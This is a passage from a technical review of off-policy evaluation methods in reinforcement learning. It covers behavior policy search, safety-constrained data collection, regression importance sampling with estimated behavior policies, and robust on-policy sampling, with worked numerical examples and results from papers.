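### Low variance and loose bounds

A deployment decision requires a lower confidence bound, and a more accurate estimate doesn't necessarily give a tighter one. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, depends on the range of the estimates, not their variance. In 2017 the researchers only conjectured that the inequality would hold for runs from a changing behavior policy. They proved it in the journal version, but warned that the bound loosens as soon as the behavior policy differs from the evaluation policy.

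The two-armed task shows how much looser the bound can become. If the evaluator knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 100, on-policy estimates can't exceed 100. At q = 0.917, the second arm has a weight of 10.9, and since the evaluator can't rule out a reward of 100 there, the limit rises to 1,090. With 100 runs and a 5% chance of error, Hoeffding's formula subtracts about 12 points from the on-policy average and about 133 from the off-policy average, even though the off-policy average is exactly right.

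Hanna and colleagues suggest Student's t-test as an alternative because it uses the variance observed in the sample, though they note that its assumption of normality is typically false for small data sets. The bootstrap is another option if the engineer stops the search and collects a fresh batch with the final behavior policy. Both methods can fail if the search overshoots. Suppose the second arm gives a reward of −1, so the true value is 9.1, and the search has reached q = 0.999. Nine times out of ten, a batch of 100 runs won't include the second arm. Every weighted return is then 10.01, so the sample has no variance and both methods give a lower bound of 10.01, which is above the true value.

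### More frequent disasters

Because BPG squares the weighted return, it makes large losses more frequent, just as it does large gains. Suppose the first arm returns −100 and represents an accident. The minimal-variance behavior policy again picks each arm in proportion to its probability under the evaluation policy times the size of its return, a ratio of 10 to 0.9. This policy causes an accident in about 92% of runs, compared with 10% for the evaluation policy, while the variance falls from 918 to 36. These figures are calculated from Proposition 5 of the journal version, not taken from an experiment.

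Their cart task had a similar structure. It ran in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and they had added a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving the track. The penalty raised the evaluation policy's variance, which left more for BPG to remove.

The behavior policy compares better if the engineer stops once the estimate reaches a given accuracy. A thousand runs of the evaluation policy would cause about 100 accidents, while the behavior policy would reach the same accuracy in 39 runs, with about 36 accidents. But it would still be unsuitable where even one accident is unacceptable, since its first run would probably cause one.

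In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) put a safety constraint on data collection. They assume the engineer has a default policy whose safety score is known and acceptable (higher scores are safer). After any number of runs, the total expected score of the policies used so far must be at least 1 − α times what the default policy would have scored. SaVeR tracks a safety budget based on cautious estimates of these scores. It explores or runs a variance-reducing policy while the budget is positive, and returns to the default policy when the budget goes negative.

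Safety constraints can make evaluation less accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues construct a task in which one unsafe action accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, and prove that no safe method can approach the accuracy of an unconstrained one at the desired rate. For tasks that meet a tractability condition, they compare SaVeR with a safe planner that is given the noise level of each reward. With ten times as much data, the gap in error between SaVeR and this planner shrinks about 32-fold, compared with tenfold for on-policy collection. The proof covers tasks with known transition probabilities and finitely many states arranged as a tree.

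SaVeR also uses a different estimator, which averages the rewards seen for each action in each state. It therefore needs more samples of actions whose rewards are noisy, regardless of how large those rewards are. An action that always loses exactly 100 points would need only one trial. The tendency to repeat disastrous actions thus comes partly from importance sampling.

The constraint still applies to a running total. If the default policy scores 1 on every run, an accident scores 0 and α is 0.1, the constraint allows SaVeR to cause an accident in up to one run in ten. A factory owner who can't accept that risk would have to set α very low, and SaVeR would then use the default policy for most runs.

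### Searching in logs and simulators

Another way to limit the harm and the cost is to choose the behavior policy before any new trials. Shuze Liu and Shangtong Zhang presented a method for this at a 2024 conference, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, have since extended it. Their behavior policy follows a formula:

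b(a|s) ∝ e(a|s) · √m(s,a)

Here m(s,a) is the expected squared return from that point on if the agent takes action a and then follows the evaluation policy. In the two-armed task, this gives q = 0.917 without a gradual search.

The quantity m is easy to learn from old logs. If r is the next reward and G the return after it, then (r + G)² = r² + 2rG + G², so m at one step equals some known or learnable terms plus the expected m at the next step. An ordinary value function has the same structure, so standard methods can estimate m without a model of the environment. Liu and colleagues prove that if m is exact, the variance is never higher than with on-policy evaluation. If m is estimated, the guarantee depends on the size of the errors. Accuracy matters most for rare, damaging actions, but logs that contain few examples of such an action are likely to give a poor estimate of its m.

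The formula also favors large losses, because m is an average of squares. Chen, Liu and Zhang addressed this problem in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). That year, Liu, Chen and Zhang also combined importance weights with a variance-reducing correction in *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, November 2025) extends the formula from evaluating policies to training them. Training algorithms also estimate returns, and noisy estimates slow them down. The method learns a separate behavior policy alongside the policy in training and uses it to collect the data. Goodall and colleagues added it to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and tested it on four simulated robots with ten runs each. The average return rose from 1,106 with plain PPO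 to 1,690 on the four-legged Ant, and from 3,527 to 4,749 on HalfCheetah. These are the best results from four settings for limiting the weights, and one of the other settings left HalfCheetah slightly below plain PPO. Goodall and colleagues prove that the variance falls when the weights have no limit, but in their experiments they capped the weights for stability and accepted some bias.

Searching in a simulator avoids real accidents during the search, but the simulator may be wrong. In August 2026, Chen, Luo and colleagues treated this problem as a two-player game in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*. An inner loop alters the simulator's transition probabilities, within limits set by the engineer, to maximize the variance. An outer loop then adjusts the behavior policy to reduce it. For linear-softmax policies, they prove that the worst-case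 variance approaches the best achievable level as the number of rounds grows, but the constant in that guarantee grows exponentially with the length of a run. If importance ratios can reach 2 at each step, a 20-step run contributes a factor of about a trillion.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on random tasks and an inventory problem, using the change in the environment that hurt each behavior policy most. The variance of BPG, the original method, rose more than that of plain on-policy evaluation, and the new method's variance rose least. An engineer who tunes BPG in a simulator and then moves to the real robot may therefore lose much of the expected gain, because the policy has concentrated its runs on events that mattered in the simulator.

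## Reweighting with an estimated behavior policy, from 2018

Unlike behavior policy search, the third line of work uses data already collected and changes only the denominator of the importance weights. Ordinary importance sampling divides by b(a|s), the probability that the behavior policy chooses action a in state s. The engineer can instead divide by an estimate of that probability, based on how often each action appears in the data. Hanna and colleagues found in 2019 that this often makes the evaluation more accurate, even when the exact probabilities are known.

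### Correcting sampling error

In the earlier one-step task, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. The behavior policy picks them equally often and the evaluation policy picks A 90% of the time, so the true value is 0.9. If A comes up in seven of ten runs, ordinary importance sampling gives each of those seven runs a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is then 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, which is higher than any policy's true value could be. Replacing 0.5 with the observed frequency, 0.7, changes the weight to 0.9/0.7 and the estimate to exactly 0.9.

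The same cancellation happens whenever A appears at least once. In one of every 1,024 sets of ten runs, on average, A never appears and the estimate is 0. The new method is therefore slightly biased, with an average estimate of 0.899. But its root-mean-square error is about 0.03, compared with 0.28 for ordinary importance sampling.

The figure of 1.26 is off because of sampling error, since A turned up more often than its true probability implies. The runs look as though they came from a policy that picks A 70% of the time, so the reweighting should use 70% as the behavior policy's probability of A. This can help even when the evaluation policy itself collected the data, in which case ordinary importance weights are all 1 and leave the sampling error uncorrected.

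The correction works because the engineer knows how often the evaluation policy would pick A. Reweighting the actions can't correct for chance in the rewards or next states, because the engineer doesn't know how often the environment should produce each one. If A gave a reward of 2 or 0 with equal chance, and five of the seven trials happened to give 2, the estimate would be 0.9 × 10/7, or about 1.29.

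Statisticians already knew of the effect. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2021), in *Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, credit Rosenbaum with showing in 1987 that using estimated treatment probabilities lowers the variance of importance sampling in causal inference. Hirano and colleagues studied more flexible estimates of those probabilities in 2003, and Henmi and colleagues proved a general result for importance sampling in 2007. Li and colleagues analyzed the method in 2015 for bandits, which are one-step tasks like the example above. Hanna, Niekum and Stone extended the method to tasks with many steps, where each action also affects the states that follow.

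### Regression importance sampling

Their method, regression importance sampling (RIS), first fits a policy to the data by maximum likelihood, choosing the one in some class of policies that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. With few states, the fitted probability of an action is the share of visits to a state on which the agent took that action. RIS then computes the importance sampling estimate from the same runs, with the fitted probabilities in place of b(a|s).

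In RIS(n), the fitted policy depends on the current state and the n states and actions before it, so RIS(0) uses only the current state. Even if the real behavior policy depends only on the current state, a longer history can capture chance patterns in the data that RIS(0) misses. Suppose a task has two steps and the behavior policy picks A or B with equal chance at each. Ten runs produce AA four times, BB four times, AB once and BA once. A appears half the time at each step, so RIS(0) makes no correction. But AA makes up 40% of the runs, compared with an expected 25%. RIS(1) fits a probability of 0.8 for A after A, so its probability for AA is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the data.

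If only the action sequence AA gives a reward of 1 and the evaluation policy picks A 90% of the time at each step, the policy's true value is 0.81. Ordinary importance sampling and RIS(0) both give 0.4 × 1.8², or about 1.30, while RIS(1) gives 0.81.

In a deterministic environment, RIS with the full history is exact if the data contain every run that the behavior policy could produce. Data from long tasks rarely come close to this. Most long histories occur only once, so the fitted probability of the action that followed is 1, and the weights are far too small.

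RIS(n) is biased for every n, but Hanna and colleagues proved that it is consistent and that its asymptotic variance (its variance once the data set is very large) is no higher than that of ordinary importance sampling. Both results require the true behavior policy to belong to the class of policies that RIS can fit. The fitted policy then converges to the true behavior policy as data accumulate, so RIS converges to ordinary importance sampling, which converges to the true value.

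They used Henmi and colleagues' theorem for the variance. The theorem concerns the distribution that generates whole samples, which here are whole runs. The log-probability of a run is a sum of terms for the policy and terms for the environment, and the environment terms don't depend on the policy's parameters. The policy that best fits the actions therefore also best fits the runs, so the theorem applies, though it doesn't cover small data sets.

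### The 2019 experiments

On a 4 × 4 grid, over 100 trials, the fitted probabilities lowered the error of every estimator the researchers tried, including the weighted and doubly robust ones. The researchers then compared different data for fitting the behavior policy. Fitting it to just the evaluation data was the only option that beat ordinary importance sampling at every sample size. Fitting it to a separate set of runs gave high error when there were few runs, and with more runs the error only approached that of ordinary importance sampling. Fitting it to both sets together also did badly with few runs, but as runs were added the error fell faster than that of ordinary importance sampling.

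The ten-run example shows why. If a second set of ten runs contains five A's, the fitted probability from that set is 0.5, and the estimate for the first set goes back to 1.26. If the engineer pools the two sets, the fitted probability is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.05. The extra runs bring the fitted policy closer to the true one, but the estimate then corrects less of the imbalance in the first set.

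The researchers compared history lengths in SinglePath, a row of five states with runs of five steps. One action always moves the agent forward and gives a reward of 1. The other moves it forward half the time and gives no reward. With small and medium amounts of data, only RIS(0) beat ordinary importance sampling. With a lot of data, RIS(4), which uses the whole history, reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻³¹, which is more than 20 orders of magnitude below that of RIS(3) and little more than computer rounding. Unlike a robot's return, the return in SinglePath depends only on the agent's actions and not on chance in the environment, so no error remains once RIS has corrected for those actions.

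The third task was a point mass with continuous actions, and the researchers fitted the behavior policy by least squares. RIS improved ordinary and per-decision importance sampling but made little difference to weighted importance sampling. On this task, a fit to pooled data still did better than ordinary importance sampling, though not as well as RIS.

The last two tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, involve simulated robots controlled by neural networks. The researchers collected 400 runs, computed the estimates and repeated this 200 times. They chose the size of the fitted network by its prediction error on held-out runs. With that size, RIS had a lower error than ordinary importance sampling on Hopper, but the difference on HalfCheetah was not statistically significant.

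When the behavior policy is estimated with a neural network rather than by counting, the result depends on when training stops. Early in training, the network gives the recorded actions low probabilities, so the weights are too large and the estimate is too high. Later, the network fits the recorded actions too closely, so the weights shrink and the estimate becomes too low. In between, the estimate passes close to the true value, but an engineer who doesn't know that value can't tell when. Stopping when the error on held-back data was lowest gave a better estimate than ordinary importance sampling, but not the best one available. On Hopper, a smaller network with higher error on held-back data had about 25% less error in the final estimate. The researchers looked for a better stopping rule and did not find one. The stopping point matters for deployment because a team could raise its own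 policy's score by ending training early.

### Errors that multiply over a run

Liu, Raghu and colleagues were much more pessimistic about estimated behavior policies. In *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018), they showed that small errors in the fitted probabilities can multiply into a bias that grows exponentially with the length of a run.

Their example is a tree in which the agent chooses between two branches at every step, and only the path that always goes left pays 1. The evaluation policy always goes left, and the behavior policy chooses at random. Suppose the fitted probability of going left is too low by a fraction δ at each step on that path. Every step then inflates the weight by 1/(1 − δ), and over H steps the expected estimate is

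(1 − δ)^(−H)

when the true value is 1. If δ is 5%, the estimate averages 2.8 for 20 steps and about 169 for 100 steps. In a simulated navigation task with 15 steps, average errors of only 0.06 in the fitted probabilities could put the value estimate off by more than 50%.

This doesn't contradict the results for RIS, because the assumptions differ. Liu and colleagues fit the behavior policy to independent data and hold its relative error fixed. RIS fits it to the same runs it uses for evaluation, so some of the difference between the fitted and true probabilities is the intended correction, and the difference shrinks as the data set grows. Hanna and colleagues make the same reply in their 2021 article to earlier theoretical results that assumed separate data.

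The reply fails if the class of policies being fitted doesn't contain the true behavior policy. Some error then remains no matter how many runs the engineer collects, and it can multiply over the steps as in the tree.

Even with the right policy class, RIS doesn't solve the problem of long horizons. In the tree, its estimate is exactly 1 if the data contain at least one run down the rewarded path, and 0 otherwise. With 20 steps and 1,000 runs, the estimate is 0 about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary importance sampling also gives 0 in those cases.

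### How much history to use

The 2019 paper left open why a longer history should help when the behavior policy ignores history, and how much bias it adds. In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explained why it helps and bounded the bias.

They began with one-step tasks, where dividing by observed frequencies gives the same result as a doubly robust estimator whose model is the average recorded reward for each action. The engineer gets the benefit of a model without building one. Fitting separate frequencies for different situations also helps, even if the behavior policy treated them all alike. For example, if a coin flip decides who gets a drug, more of the severely ill patients may get it by chance, and only a fit that takes severity into account can correct for this. In longer tasks,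 taking history into account can correct for chance imbalances in the same way.

For m runs of about L steps, they showed that the mean squared error of RIS(n) is

V(n)/m + a remainder of order (n + 1) · C^(2L) · R² / (m^1.5 · ε²)

V(n) is the variance that remains after the fit removes the part that randomness in the actions can explain, and it never rises as n grows. R is the largest possible reward, C is the largest ratio of an action's probability under the evaluation policy to its probability under the fitted policy, and ε is the smallest probability the fitted policy can give an action. The remainder, which limits the effect of bias, increases with n. It shrinks faster than the first term as the number of runs grows, so long histories eventually do better, but that may take a great many runs. With C = 1.8 and L = 20, the factor C^(2L) is about 16 billion. The remainder is a worst-case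 limit, and the actual bias may be far smaller.

The effect on large-sample variance depends on the estimator:

| Estimator | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or per-decision importance sampling | Lower or unchanged |
| Doubly robust, inaccurate model | Lower or unchanged |
| Doubly robust, correct model | Unchanged |
| Marginalized importance sampling | Higher or unchanged |

Conditioning the estimated behavior policy on history does not reduce the variance of a doubly robust estimator whose model is correct. Marginalized importance sampling, which Pavse and Hanna used for the ant robot, avoids multiplying ratios over a whole run. Adding history brings the multiplication back, and with the full history the method becomes per-decision importance sampling.

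Simulations of a pole balanced on a cart followed this pattern. Longer histories generally lowered the error of per-decision importance sampling and of a doubly robust estimator with a wrong model when data were plentiful. They consistently made marginalized importance sampling worse. Estimated probabilities generally produced more bias than the true ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing the history length by weighing the estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories. They report good results but do not publish the simulations. Their printed formula subtracts the penalty from a quantity to be minimized, which would reward longer histories, so anyone using the rule would need to reverse the penalty's sign.

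### Records of human decisions

When the behavior policy is unknown, an analyst can now use importance sampling as well as model-based bounds. With hospital records, for example, the analyst can fit a policy to the doctors' choices and compute importance weights from it.

A model fitted to doctors' choices is harder to trust than the fits in the experiments, where the researchers had access to the behavior policy and could choose a suitable class of models. Nobody knows the right class for doctors. The doctors must also have had some chance of choosing every treatment the new policy might choose, which is required even when the probabilities are known. And the records must contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

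The estimate can be wrong if the records leave out something that doctors used to choose treatments. Suppose a drug has no effect. Half the patients are severely ill and have a 20% chance of survival, while the other half have an 80% chance. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others, but the records don't include severity. The fitted policy therefore gives every patient a 50% chance of getting the drug, and the estimated survival rate is 32% if everyone gets it and 68% if nobody does. The true rate is 50% either way. More records without severity would make the analyst more confident in these estimates without correcting them.

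If a computer had assigned the drug and logged the probability it used for each patient, ordinary importance sampling would have avoided this problem. Its estimates would average 50% even though the records omit severity. A factory or hospital that uses software to make decisions should therefore log the probabilities, even if its analysts later use RIS.

Hospital records also reflect the habits of many doctors. In *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) pooled such data and fit one average policy to it, without needing to know who made each decision or how many decision-makers there were. They used the estimated policy in a form of marginalized importance sampling and proved that, with a large data set, the error in the estimated ratios of state visits is no higher than with the exact average policy.

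### Training and data collection

The 2021 article also applies the correction to training. Many algorithms run the current policy for a batch of steps, estimate which changes would raise its return, and update it. An action that appears too often in the batch has too much influence on the update. Hanna and colleagues reweighted each action by its true probability divided by its fitted probability, and learning was faster on four simulated tasks.

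On a version of mountain car, the gain was largest for medium-sized batches. Large batches have little sampling error to correct, while small ones omit some actions, which biases the correction. In cart-pole, refitting only the last layer of the policy network worked better than training a whole new network. Fitting a policy takes extra computation in every case.

An engineer who can still run trials can reduce sampling error while collecting data. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions that return 2 and 4. The evaluation policy picks each with equal probability, so its value is 3. After three trials, the first action has been taken twice and the second once. If the evaluation policy chooses the action in the fourth trial, the expected average over all four trials is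 2.75. If the engineer deliberately takes the second action, the average is 3. The fourth trial is then off-policy, but it makes the data set more representative of the evaluation policy.

Robust On-Policy Sampling (ROS) automates this. Before each action it computes how the evaluation policy's parameters would have to change to make the actions recorded so far more probable, and then takes one step in the opposite direction:

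θ_b = θ_e − α · ∇ℒ

Here θ_e and θ_b are the parameters of the evaluation policy and the data-collecting policy, α is the step size, and ∇ℒ is the gradient of the average log-probability of the recorded actions, computed at θ_e. The update makes actions that have appeared too often less likely on the next step and those that have appeared too rarely more likely. The computation per step doesn't grow with the data set. The final estimate averages the returns without importance weights.

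Zhong and colleagues proved that the proportions of actions taken in a given state approach the evaluation policy's probabilities faster than when that policy collects the data. In their experiments, this lowered the mean squared error of the value estimates.

Behavior policy search can make accidents more frequent, whereas ROS is designed to match the evaluation policy's own rate of dangerous actions. If that policy takes such an action once in a hundred visits to a state, ROS targets about the same rate, and becomes more likely to take the action if it hasn't appeared for a while. Neither method can help an engineer who must not run the new policy at all. The runs in ROS also depend on one another, so an engineer can't simply apply the usual bootstrap, which treats runs as independent.
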